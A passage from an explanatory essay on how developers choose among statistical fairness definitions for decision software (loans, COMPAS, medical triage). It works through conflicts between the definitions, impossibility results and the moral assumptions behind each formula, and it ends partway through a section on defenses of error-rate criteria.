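# How developers choose a fairness definition, and the ethical training the choice requires

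## What choosing a fairness definition involves

Banks, employers, courts and welfare offices use software to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, bail or a visit from an investigator. Much of this software learns its rules from past cases, and its results often differ between men and women or between ethnic groups. A fairness definition states precisely what must hold for such decisions to count as fair, usually that some rate be the same in every group. A fairness metric is the number a team computes from data to check how far a system meets the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* cites one list of eleven statistical definitions. In most real situations the popular definitions exclude one another, so a system that is fair by one is unfair by another. Developers can use statistics to measure how large the conflict is, but which definition to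 give up is not a statistical question.

### A loan example

The simplest system is a binary classifier, a program that sorts people into two classes. For example, a bank might use one to predict whether each loan applicant will repay or default, and approve everyone it predicts will repay. Its errors are either false positives, where the bank approves someone who defaults, or false negatives, where it refuses someone who would have repaid. The confusion matrix is a table that counts both kinds of error and both kinds of correct prediction.

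Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 30 would, so the groups' base rates are 60% and 30%. In both groups, the classifier approves 80% of the people who would repay (its true positive rate, or TPR) and 20% of the people who would default (its false positive rate, or FPR).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positives, TP) | 48 | 24 |
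| Approved, would default (false positives, FP) | 8 | 14 |
| Refused, would repay (false negatives, FN) | 12 | 6 |
| Refused, would default (true negatives, TN) | 32 | 56 |

Is this bank treating the two groups fairly? The standard group definitions give different answers.

| Definition | What must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share approved: (TP + FP) / all applicants | 56% | 38% |
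| Equal opportunity | TPR: TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| Equalized odds | TPR, and also FPR: FP / (FP + TN) | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |
| Predictive parity | Share of approved applicants who repay: TP / (TP + FP) | 86% | 63% |

Statistical parity (also called demographic parity) fails by a wide margin, because group B's selection rate is 68% of group A's. This fails even the looser "four-fifths rule" of American employment law, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favored group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the rule as now a general convention in fairness research.

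Equalized odds holds exactly in this example. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the name and proposed the definition as a replacement for statistical parity, to which it raised two objections. A bank could satisfy parity by approving good risks in one group and picking people at random in the other, as long as the approval percentages matched. Parity also rules out a perfect classifier, which here would approve 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. The paper also defines equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalized odds that protects only the people who would repay.

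Predictive parity also fails, because an approval is a much better sign of repayment in group A than in group B. A loan officer who noticed this would have a reason to treat the two groups' approvals differently.

Many systems produce a score first and turn it into a decision with a cutoff. A further definition, calibration within groups, applies to these scores. It requires, for example, that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group repay. Calibration within groups doesn't guarantee predictive parity, though the two sound similar. If the approved applicants in group A all scored 0.9 and those in group B all scored 0.7, the score could be perfectly calibrated while 90% of group A's approved applicants repaid and 70% of group B's did.

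Two other approaches don't use group rates. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar predictions, so someone must decide what makes two people similar. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group and whatever else in their life depends on that had changed too.

The choice of denominator can determine whether a disparity appears. The bank's false positive rate, which divides false positives by the number of would-be defaulters, is 20% in both groups. Dividing the same errors by all applicants gives a different figure, best called the false positive share, which is 8% for group A and 14% for group B.

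### Why the definitions conflict

Other numbers would not have rescued the bank. Write p for a group's base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of approved applicants who repay. Out of N applicants, the true positives number TPR × p × N and the false positives FPR × (1 − p) × N. Divide the second by the first and the result is the ratio of defaulters to repayers among approved applicants, which is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Rearranging gives

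FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova (2017) used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain the conflict. It holds for any classifier that approves at least some people who repay. For group A it gives 1.5 × 0.167 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B 0.429 × 0.583 × 0.8 = 0.2.

Suppose the bank also wants predictive parity. It finds a better way to screen group B, still approves 24 of the 30 who would repay, and cuts the false positives from 14 to 4. Approved applicants now repay 86% of the time in both groups. But equalized odds no longer holds, because group B's false positive rate has dropped to 5.7% while group A's is still 20%. Among applicants who would not repay, those in group A are three and a half times as likely to get a loan as those in group B. That factor is the ratio of the two p / (1 − p) terms, which the bank does not control.

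There are two ways out. If the base rates are equal, the p / (1 − p) terms match, and equal error rates bring equal predictive values with them. The other way out is for the bank to approve nobody who defaults, since the middle term is then zero in both groups; perfect prediction is the usual example. (A classifier so bad that everyone it approves defaults would also qualify.)

Statistical parity and equalized odds conflict for a related reason. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) works through the conflict with a mortgage example. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their approval rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR), which in the loan example is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. The approval rates match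 only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, in which case the classifier is no better than random selection. Perfect prediction widens the gap to 30 points, the full difference in base rates.

The same problem arises with scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered a score that is calibrated within groups and also balanced, meaning that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who would default. If those two averages are x and y, then in the loan example 60x + 40y = 60 and 30x + 70y = 30, because calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to the number of people who repay. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting all three conditions even approximately requires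 nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

Moving the cutoff doesn't close the gap in error rates between groups either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) charts a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and the gap remains at every cutoff. Using a separate cutoff for each group can close it, but then two people with the same score may get different decisions.

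*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives the most general result so far. It shows that when base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three broad requirements: the same distribution of scores in each group, the same distribution across groups among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score in each group. It also proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a system as fair. If the two groups' data differ at all, some criterion outside the checklist fails, even when base rates are equal. This second result is probably not very alarming, since the failing criterion might compare some obscure mix of features that nobody would complain about. But it does mean that developers can't avoid choosing among criteria by checking them all.

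### How the problem arose

Psychologists who study tests faced the same conflict between fairness definitions half a century ago. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 raised suspicions that employment and admissions tests were biased, and researchers set out to measure whether they were. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this history. In the 1960s Anne Cleary called a test biased if its predictions for some subgroup were consistently too high or too low. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in each group. (By that standard, the bank in the loan example approves too few people in group A, with 56 approvals for 60 good risks, compared with 38 for 30 in the other group.) The same year Richard Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria are incompatible unless the test predicts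 perfectly or group membership is unrelated to the outcome. Computer scientists rediscovered essentially the same exceptions in 2016.

More definitions followed. Nancy Cole published the equivalent of equal opportunity in 1973, and Robert Linn described predictive parity that year without endorsing it. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick had described equalized odds by 1976, when the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to the subject. Work on quantitative definitions then largely stopped, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell because nobody could say when one definition was preferable to another. Some of the participants had anticipated this problem. Linn wrote in 1976 that "values are implicit in the models," and he wanted people to deal with them explicitly. In 2001, Cole judged that decades of research had produced no clear procedure for avoiding unfairness.

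In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* raised the question again with an investigation of COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. "Positive" here means "high risk", so a false positive harms the defendant. Using records from Broward County, Florida, the reporters found that among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had been labeled low risk. The vendor, Northpointe, rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that the score satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups.

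Both sides' numbers were correct. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* show that 63% of black and 59% of white defendants with a higher-risk label went on to reoffend. The base rates of reoffending were 51% and 39%, respectively. Applied to these counts, the identity gives exactly the false positive rates ProPublica reported. If the labels had been equally reliable in both groups and had identified the same share of reoffenders, the difference in base rates alone would still have made the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mostly because COMPAS labeled 72% of black reoffenders higher-risk but only 52% of white ones.

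By the end of 2016, four groups of researchers had separately concluded that no score could satisfy both sides, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. One group, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, wrote in The Washington Post (2016) that the disagreement centered on "a subtle ethical question".

The mathematics takes the base rates as given, but here they are rates of new arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. Some scholars also think that people read too much into the theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Ben Green and Lily Hu, who say that treating an incompatibility of statistics as an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". That seems right, but a bank or a court still has to set its cutoffs somewhere, and wherever it sets them, some of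 these rates will be unequal.

### Who makes the choice

The vendor of COMPAS, Northpointe, chose its fairness definition, telling ProPublica that it had devised the algorithm to be equally accurate for black and white defendants. Chouldechova showed an alternative by changing how the Broward County scores were interpreted so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. This left predictive accuracy at 59% for white defendants and raised it from 63% to 69% for black defendants. The change widened the gap in predictive parity but closed the gap in error rates that ProPublica had complained about. County officials said they had not changed how they used the scores.

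Sometimes a public body chooses the fairness definition. In 1981 the US Employment Service began to rank test-takers against members of their own ethnic group, and Hutchinson and Mitchell note that it did so without public debate. Congress banned the practice ten years later. In the Netherlands, the national human rights institute has an assessment framework for cases where profiling selects people for closer investigation. It requires a check on whether the people selected mirror the population, and Bargh and colleagues prove that this check is equivalent to statistical parity. Statistical parity is practical for regulators because it needs no data on who would have repaid or reoffended. A bank, for instance, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry's research center, want officials to examine the base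 rates before relying on statistical parity.

When no law, regulator or client has specified a fairness definition, the people who build and test the system choose one, though perhaps not deliberately. They do so by deciding which groups to compare, what counts as a good outcome in the data, where to set the cutoff and which rates to include in the evaluation report.

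## The moral judgments inside a fairness formula

A developer who picks a fairness metric for a lending model takes a position on how much a loan benefits people and on who has a claim to one, usually without writing either down. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) show how to make these positions explicit. They start from one general condition with four components, each a moral choice, and prove that the standard group fairness definitions are special cases of it. A developer can then work backwards from a formula to the moral claims that would justify it.

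### Four components

The first component is the utility of the people decided upon, a number for how much good or harm each outcome does them. A yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes, so there are four numbers to set. Let D be 1 if the bank approves an applicant and 0 if it refuses, and let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if they would default. The applicant's utility is

U = w11 × D × Y + w10 × D × (1 − Y) + w01 × (1 − D) × Y + w00 × (1 − D) × (1 − Y)

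The first digit of each weight stands for the decision and the second for the outcome, so w10 is the value of lending to someone who will default. For any one applicant, three of the four terms are zero.

The relevant groups are the ones whose average utilities the developer compares. Baumann and colleagues want group membership to be at least a weak cause of the inequality, so that developers don't compare groups that differ only by coincidence. The claim differentiator, J, is the feature, such as need or merit, that gives some people a stronger moral claim to the benefit than others. People with the same value of J have equal claims.

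Last is the pattern of justice, the rule for what makes a distribution just. The egalitarian pattern requires

E(U | J = j, A = 0) = E(U | J = j, A = 1)

Here E means the average, and the variable A shows which group a person belongs to (0 for group A in the loan example, 1 for group B). Under this formula, people with equal claims should do equally well on average, whichever group they belong to.

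### Deriving the standard definitions

Statistical parity follows if a loan is worth the same to everyone who gets it and there is no claim differentiator. If w11 = w10 = 1 and w01 = w00 = 0, utility equals D, each group's average utility is its approval rate, and the egalitarian condition requires the approval rates to match. The same holds for any two different values, w1 for approval and w0 for refusal, because a group's average is then w0 + (w1 − w0) × P(D = 1 | A = a), and the two averages are equal only if the approval rates are.

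For equal opportunity, the claim differentiator is Y, and only people with Y = 1 count. For these would-be repayers the utility equation shrinks to w01 + (w11 − w01) × D, so a group's average is

w01 + (w11 − w01) × P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)

The probability in that expression is the true positive rate. If approval makes some difference to people who would repay, the averages are equal only if the true positive rates are equal.

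Predictive parity uses the bank's own decision as the claim differentiator and looks only at approved applicants. Their utility is w10 + (w11 − w10) × Y, and a group's average is

w10 + (w11 − w10) × P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a)

This time the probability is the share of approved applicants who repay.

| Definition | Condition on the weights | Claim differentiator | People compared |
|---|---|---|---|
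| Statistical parity | w11 = w10 ≠ w01 = w00 | None | All applicants |
| Equal opportunity | w11 ≠ w01 | Y | Those who would repay |
| Equalized odds | w11 ≠ w01 and w10 ≠ w00 | Y | Those who would repay and, separately, those who would default |
| Predictive parity | w11 ≠ w10 | D | Those the bank approves |

In every row the weights are the same for both groups and the pattern is equality.

A bank that adopts statistical parity as a matter of justice must believe that a loan benefits applicants who default as much as those who repay, and that being able to repay gives no applicant a stronger claim to a loan.

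Equal opportunity assumes that only people who would repay have a claim, and that a loan is worth the same to each of them. It leaves out the consequences for everyone else. Baumann and colleagues point out that this is disputable, since a loan may help someone who can't repay it, and default may also do them serious harm.

Equalized odds takes the would-be defaulters into account again, but it requires only that w10 and w00 differ. The bank doesn't have to decide whether a bad loan helps or harms the borrower. This makes it easy to apply the formula in another setting where it means something else. Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, compare hiring with predictions of reoffending. A false positive in hiring gives a job to someone unfit for it, who may later lose it. In criminal justice, a false positive can keep someone in jail who would not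 have reoffended. Equalizing the two groups' false positive rates is the same calculation in both cases.

Predictive parity does the least to protect people the bank turns away. In group A, 48 of the 56 approved applicants repay. If the bank approved just seven people from group B, six of whom repay, the share of approved applicants who repay would be the same in both groups. The bank would still have refused 24 of the 30 people in group B who would have repaid.

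All four definitions also give each outcome the same value in every group. Baumann and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that the same resources don't give everyone the same options. A loan may matter more to a family without savings, so if one group has less wealth, a developer could reasonably weight that group's outcomes differently.

### What applicants deserve

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, 2018) connected fairness definitions to equality of opportunity, the ideal that people's prospects should depend on what they can be held responsible for rather than on their circumstances. They measured each person's advantage as what the person gets minus what they deserve.

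For equalized odds, the decision, D, is what applicants get, and the true outcome, Y, determines what they deserve. A good borrower the bank refuses has an advantage of −1, a defaulter it approves has +1, and everyone else has 0. Equalized odds holds when people who deserve the same have the same chances of each result in both groups. Statistical parity follows from assuming that everyone deserves the same. Heidari and colleagues class both as versions of the philosopher John Rawls's view that people with equal talent, and equal willingness to use it, should have equal prospects.

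Predictive parity doesn't fit Rawls's view of equal opportunity, because what people deserve would depend on the model's own prediction. Heidari and colleagues place it under luck egalitarianism, which accepts inequalities that come from people's choices but not those that come from luck. The economist John Roemer, who developed a version of this view, judges a person's effort by ranking it among people in the same circumstances. Suppose two women, Alice and Anna, have five and three years of education, and two men, Ben and Bob, have seven and five. Rawls's principle gives Alice the same job prospects as Bob because they have equal education, while Roemer's gives her the same prospects as Ben because each ranks first for their gender.

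The moral case for predictive parity depends partly on whether a prediction can measure what someone deserves. Heidari and colleagues mention drunk driving, where the law punishes equally risky drivers equally, although only a few of them crash. Their fuller example is an online course that predicts whether each student would pass a difficult oral exam. Students who fail must wait a year to retake it, so a reliable prediction is valuable, and it reflects how each student has studied. But students use the prediction only as advice and can take the exam regardless. A bank uses its prediction to decide who gets a loan, and that prediction may rest on things applicants never chose. The moral case for predictive parity is therefore probably weaker for lending than for advice.

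This mapping also gives the impossibility results a moral interpretation. Equalized odds fits the assumption that people with the same outcome are equally deserving, while predictive parity fits the assumption that people with the same prediction are. Heidari and colleagues conclude that satisfying both is often morally unnecessary, because usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given case. This makes the mathematical conflict less troubling, but someone still has to decide which assumption, if either, to accept. The outcome may be a poor guide to what people deserve, because past injustice may have shaped it.

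### Replacing equality

Baumann and colleagues describe three other patterns of justice. Maximin, which Rawls defended, selects the rule that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Prioritarianism adds up the groups' utilities but gives the worst-off group extra weight. Sufficientarianism requires every group to reach a minimum level of utility and allows inequality above it.

Switching from equality to maximin can reverse the verdict on a system even when the other three components stay the same. The bank in the loan example approves 80% of the applicants in each group who would repay, so it satisfies equal opportunity. Suppose it buys better data and now approves 58 of the 60 such applicants in group A and 27 of the 30 in group B. The true positive rates rise to 97% and 90%. More applicants who would repay get loans in both groups, but the system no longer satisfies equal opportunity.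 By the maximin standard the new system is better, because the lower of the two rates has risen from 80% to 90%.

The bank could restore equality by refusing four more good borrowers in group A, which would bring that group down to 54 out of 60, or 90%. Nobody in group B would gain. Philosophers call this leveling down. A long-standing objection to egalitarianism is that if equality is all that matters, making some people worse off and nobody better off can count as an improvement. Maximin neither requires nor forbids the four refusals, since the worst-off group's rate is 90% either way. Prioritarianism forbids them because group A's loss lowers the total.

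Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that developers often level down without intending to. In the paper's hypothetical example, a system that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among black patients than among white patients. The developers first flag more of the borderline black patients as high risk. This catches more cancers but also leads to unnecessary scans, and eventually there are too many to justify flagging more patients. If a gap remains, the only way to close it is to stop flagging some white patients, including some who will develop cancer, which doesn't help any black patient.

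Software tends to do this because it looks for the most accurate model that satisfies the chosen definition. Reversing a high-confidence prediction reduces expected accuracy a lot, while reversing a borderline one reduces it little. The most accurate way to close a gap is therefore to change borderline predictions in both groups, upward in the group that is behind and downward in the group that is ahead. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn they enforced three definitions in turn on a standard data set, and each time the gap closed partly because the better-performing group did worse. AI Fairness 360 gave a similar result. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite research by Zietlow and colleagues on computer vision, where most fairness methods reduced the average true positive rate for every group.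 Those reductions may be due more to poor methods than to equality, since the methods' developers had not measured error rates on fresh data.

The toolkit tests don't prove that the losses were pointless. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge this, and they object to cases where one group's loss does nothing for the other. But when a bank has a fixed lending budget, money it withholds from one group can go to the other. Developers often can't tell which case they are in, since a fairness report usually gives only the difference between two rates. A gap that shrinks from 10 points to 2 looks the same whether one group gained or the other lost.

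Most egalitarians value people's welfare as well as equality, so they can answer the leveling-down objection by saying that leveling down improves matters in one respect but is still wrong overall. A second answer is that equality may have good effects, such as less stigma or envy, that sometimes justify a loss. The first answer is little help to a developer whose software weighs only equality and overall accuracy, because neither measures anyone's welfare. The second requires evidence that the good effects outweigh the harm, and Mittelstadt and colleagues find that the field doesn't do the measurement needed to show this.

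They propose minimum rate constraints instead, such as requiring the system to catch at least a certain share of cancers in every group. In the four-component framework, this replaces equality with sufficientarianism. Baumann and colleagues suggest a hybrid that keeps equality but gives each group a floor based on how it would fare without any fairness requirement. Most practice has not moved in this direction. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) still classes the common group metrics as egalitarian and treats the other patterns as extensions. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also lists leveling down among the limitations of group fairness criteria.

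### When a benefit is a harm

A mistake about utility can do as much harm as choosing the wrong pattern. Suppose a default hurts an applicant as much as a repaid loan helps, so that w11 = 1, w10 = −1 and a refusal counts as 0. Under the bank's original system, group B's total is 24 − 14 = 10. To equalize approval rates, as statistical parity requires, the bank raises group B's approvals from 38 to 56. The extra 18 people must come from the 62 it had refused, of whom only 6 would repay. If the bank picks them at random, about 16 will default, and group B's total will fall to about −4.5, leaving the group worse off than if the bank had lent it nothing.

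Baumann and colleagues use a medical case to make the same point. A hospital has a drug that cures a cancer but causes severe side effects in some patients. They measure utility in years of healthy life lost: 0 for a patient who is cured without side effects, −0.4 for one who goes untreated, and −0.8 for one who is cured but has the side effects. The drug is worth taking only for patients with at least a 50% chance of avoiding the side effects, so the hospital treats those patients. Patients from a minority group are less likely to meet that threshold, because the drug's developers tested it mostly on other people. To equalize treatment rates, the hospital would have to treat minority patients whom the drug will probably harm, withhold it from majority patients whom it will probably help, or do some of each, which would leave both groups worse off.

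With these utilities and the maximin pattern, the hospital would reject that policy. The example has to change both the utilities and the pattern. If every treatment counted as a benefit, maximin would require the hospital to treat everybody. If the hospital used the realistic utilities but kept equality as the pattern, it could still close the gap by denying majority patients a drug that would help them.

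Heidari and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation with data on 1,994 American communities. They trained models to predict violent crime rates and compared two ways of making the predictions fair to neighborhoods where most residents belonged to ethnic minorities. One method reduced the differences in prediction error between groups, and the other maximized the average utility of whichever group was worse off. The first method soon brought the differences in error close to zero but left the disadvantaged group with a very low average utility. Heidari and colleagues made up the utility functions, so we can't infer from the simulation how often this happens in practice.

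### A defense of statistical parity that fails

Some published arguments for a metric only appear to supply the missing moral reasons. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) examines an influential one from a 2016 paper by Sorelle Friedler and two co-authors. The 2016 argument distinguishes between the qualities a decision should depend on, the evidence the decision-maker can observe, and the decision itself. For a bank loan, these are the applicant's actual ability to repay, the credit record, and the approval or refusal.

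Suppose that women and men are equally able to repay, but lenders have been more lenient with men who paid late, so men's records look better. The records then show a difference in ability to repay that doesn't exist, and equal approval rates would correct for it. Hertweck and colleagues summarize the argument as a rule that developers should use statistical parity if and only if the groups are really equal and the measurements are biased.

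Friedler and her co-authors define the properties they want in terms of distances. They call these properties "fairness" and "non-discrimination", which is partly why their argument sounds moral. "Fairness" means that people who are close together in actual ability receive similar decisions. "Non-discrimination" means that the difference between groups isn't noticeably larger in the decisions than in actual ability. The argument shows when statistical parity preserves these distances, but not why anyone is wronged when they change.

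One possible moral premise is that nobody should lose out because of something they aren't responsible for. Women aren't responsible for the lenders' leniency toward men. But suppose women really do repay less often because more of them are raising children alone. Now the groups differ in actual ability, so under the original rule statistical parity shouldn't be used. The moral premise supports using it, since many of these women aren't responsible for the social conditions that make repayment harder. (Hertweck and colleagues take both lending examples from the Oxford researcher Reuben Binns.)

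Hertweck and colleagues therefore try the most natural repair, a moral version of the rule that calls for statistical parity if and only if the groups have equal potential at birth and either biased measurement or social injustice has made them look different. A social influence counts only if it is unjust, and not all are. Some philosophers, for example, think it's fine that children whose parents read them bedtime stories end up with an advantage.

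They then use two invented cases to reject the repaired rule too. In one, discrimination has kept a group of women poor and living near chemical plants, and pollution gives more of their children a severe disorder. A treatment before birth cures it but causes monthly migraines, and doctors have a perfect test for who needs it. The two groups had equal potential, and the injustice is obvious, so the rule requires equal treatment rates. But to equalize the rates, doctors would have to leave a sick child untreated or treat a healthy one, and nobody would be better off.

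The other case involves drones that rescue people from a flood. They save the most lives by flying to the crowded city, where one ethnic group mostly lives. Members of that group are then ten times as likely to be rescued as members of the group in the suburbs. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for equal chances here, even if no injustice explains where people live. They admit this case is less robust, and they would balance equal chances against the number of lives saved.

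A defender of statistical parity might reply that the medical case is unusual because the treatment harms people who don't need it. Hertweck and colleagues answer that many other things algorithms distribute can also harm some of the people who receive them. A university place can harm a student who isn't ready for it, and parole can harm a prisoner who reoffends and returns with a longer record. This seems a good answer, and one counterexample is enough to refute an "if and only if" rule. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that past injustice is often a reason to use statistical parity. Hertweck and colleagues suggest that developers also need to ask how the decisions distribute utility. All three later co-authored the four-component framework, which includes that question.

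The web demo of AI Fairness 360 has presented Friedler's distinction between trustworthy and biased measurement as guidance for choosing a metric. A developer who knows statistics well could check the argument, find no mistake, and conclude that there was a moral reason for the choice. To notice what the argument leaves out, the developer would have to ask which moral premise connects a mathematical property to a duty, and then test that premise on cases where it might fail. These are routine exercises in moral philosophy, but a statistics course has little reason to teach them. Deng and Varzi argue that a formula provides only the "syntax" of fairness, and that people who know the setting have to supply the meaning.

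### The older debates behind the formulas

Many of these questions predate machine learning. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, surveys the political philosophy that the definitions echo. He starts with theories of what makes discrimination wrong and finds that two of them fit software badly. On the first theory, discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's contempt or ill will, which a model can't have, although the people who build it can. On the second, it is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals. That standard would rule out every predictive system and most human judgment, since even an employment test generalizes from scores to job performance. Binns concludes that "fairness" in machine learning is best understood as a placeholder for several egalitarian ideas.

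One of these debates is about what people should have equal amounts of. The candidates include welfare, resources, the ability to do certain things, and standing as citizens. A developer faces this question when setting the utility weights. A loan mainly affects a person's resources, while a ban from an online forum affects their welfare or what they are able to do. Binns also notes that most work on fair machine learning treats an outcome as equally valuable to every group. He thinks this may be safe for loans and jobs but is less safe for recommendations, where people want different things.

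The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that different parts of life have different rules of justice. This would explain why most people accept a test for a job but not for the right to vote. Binns suggests that equal opportunity may suit job interviews or insurance, and that something closer to statistical parity may suit airport security checks, where singling out one group could damage social solidarity even if base rates differ.

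The debate about luck and desert bears on the claim differentiator. The COMPAS risk score didn't use race as an input, but it did use facts about defendants' families, friends and neighborhoods. A luck egalitarian would object to using anything people didn't choose, even inputs that don't correlate with race. But choice is an imperfect test. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected that luck egalitarianism would offer nothing to people who give up paid work to care for a relative, since they chose to do so. Similarly, it would seem wrong for a court to count living in a high-crime neighborhood against someone who stayed to help improve it.

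Binns also describes a view on which the justice of an inequality depends on how it arose. The fairness formulas don't include that history. He thinks a court choosing a metric should consider why two groups' rearrest rates differ, though he doesn't claim that this would settle the choice. This is hard to do in practice because the relevant facts, such as a person's upbringing and the choices open to them, are rarely in the data.

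### What the framework leaves undone

The four components cover many of these judgments but not all of them. Baumann and colleagues compare group averages, which can hide large differences within a group. They also say that their framework does not cover Robert Nozick's libertarian theory of justice, which holds that a distribution is just if people acquired what they have legitimately. Outcomes also don't show how a system reached them. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes models that satisfy statistical parity while using different reasoning for different groups. For example, one feature might count in a group's favor and another against it, so that the two effects cancel out.

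The larger gap is that the framework doesn't specify what to choose. Baumann and colleagues give no general method for quantifying utility and acknowledge that this is hard in practice. Choosing the pattern is hard too. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) observes that the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who tries to derive fairness metrics from Rawls's theory, defends choosing that theory only by citing Rawls's influence on current debates, and that the choice needs its own justification.

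Heidari and colleagues say that deciding what people are accountable for is arguably outside computer scientists' expertise, and they leave it to stakeholders and experts in the relevant field. They expect reasonable people to disagree, but say this doesn't make every definition equally acceptable in a given case. A developer at the bank can use the framework to see that equal opportunity ignores what happens to defaulters. Whether it should is a moral question, and moral philosophers disagree about such questions too.

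## Whether moral philosophy can settle the choice

In *(Machine) Learning to Be Like Thee?*, Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito (2023) argue for training developers who lack a background in moral philosophy. They start from the fact that machine learning copies patterns from past data. A program that learns from a company's old hiring records will favor the kinds of people the company used to hire. Anyone who simply follows its recommendations is treating what happened as what ought to happen, which is a mistake because, as David Hume pointed out, facts alone can't show what anyone should do.

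A team can correct the pattern when it selects the data, builds the model or reviews the output. At each stage, somebody has to recognize what is wrong with the status quo and know what to change. Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito (2023) thought that algorithms couldn't do this, so they concluded that developers need an education in moral philosophy. They want universities to make ethics a core part of AI degrees, companies to train the developers they hire, and regulators to set standards and certification.

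The argument shows that developers need moral judgment, but it makes a weaker case that philosophy supplies that judgment. It relies mainly on an analogy with children, who learn right from wrong through chosen examples, rules and correction. Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito concede that educated people often act unethically, so they claim only that education is necessary. They refer the question of who can define what is ethical to moral philosophy, so it matters whether moral philosophers have an answer.

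### A fair prediction about coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Hedden (2021) argues that most of the candidates can be eliminated. He examines eleven statistical criteria, including all the group definitions from the loan example, by finding a clearly fair prediction and checking which criteria it violates. If a fair prediction can violate a criterion, that criterion isn't a necessary condition of fairness.

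In his example, everyone gets a coin at random and then goes at random into room A or room B. The coins have different biases, and each carries a label with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coins will land heads. The algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores which room the person is in, and no other method can be expected to do as well.

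Suppose there are 20 people in each room and the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75 and 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6 and 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Share of people predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that come true | 75% | 60% |

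In Hedden's coin-flip example, the algorithm violates statistical parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and every other criterion on his list except calibration within groups. Calibration holds because a score of 0.6 always goes with a 60% chance of heads. Yet the algorithm treats nobody worse for being in room B.

The error rates differ because room A happens to contain clear cases and room B contains close calls, and even the best predictor makes more mistakes on close calls. The impossibility theorems don't explain the difference, since the base rate is 50% in both rooms.

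Hedden's conclusion is narrow. He doesn't think calibration is enough for fairness, and he says only that it is "perhaps" necessary. He allows that a gap in error rates can be evidence of unfairness. He also admits that race, unlike a room assignment, has a history of oppression behind it and affects how people live. He argues that a single counterexample, however artificial, refutes a claim of necessity. He is right about the logic, but that leaves open how much a bank should conclude from his counterexample.

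### Defenses of error rates

Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes an objection to Hedden's argument that she developed with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. Anyone can learn a coin's bias by tossing that coin a thousand times. A bank can't do this with a loan applicant, so it predicts from how other people with similar records behaved. Almost all machine learning about people works this way. Hertweck and her co-authors accept Hedden's argument for coins, but they think the error-rate definitions might still be necessary for predictions based on other people's data.

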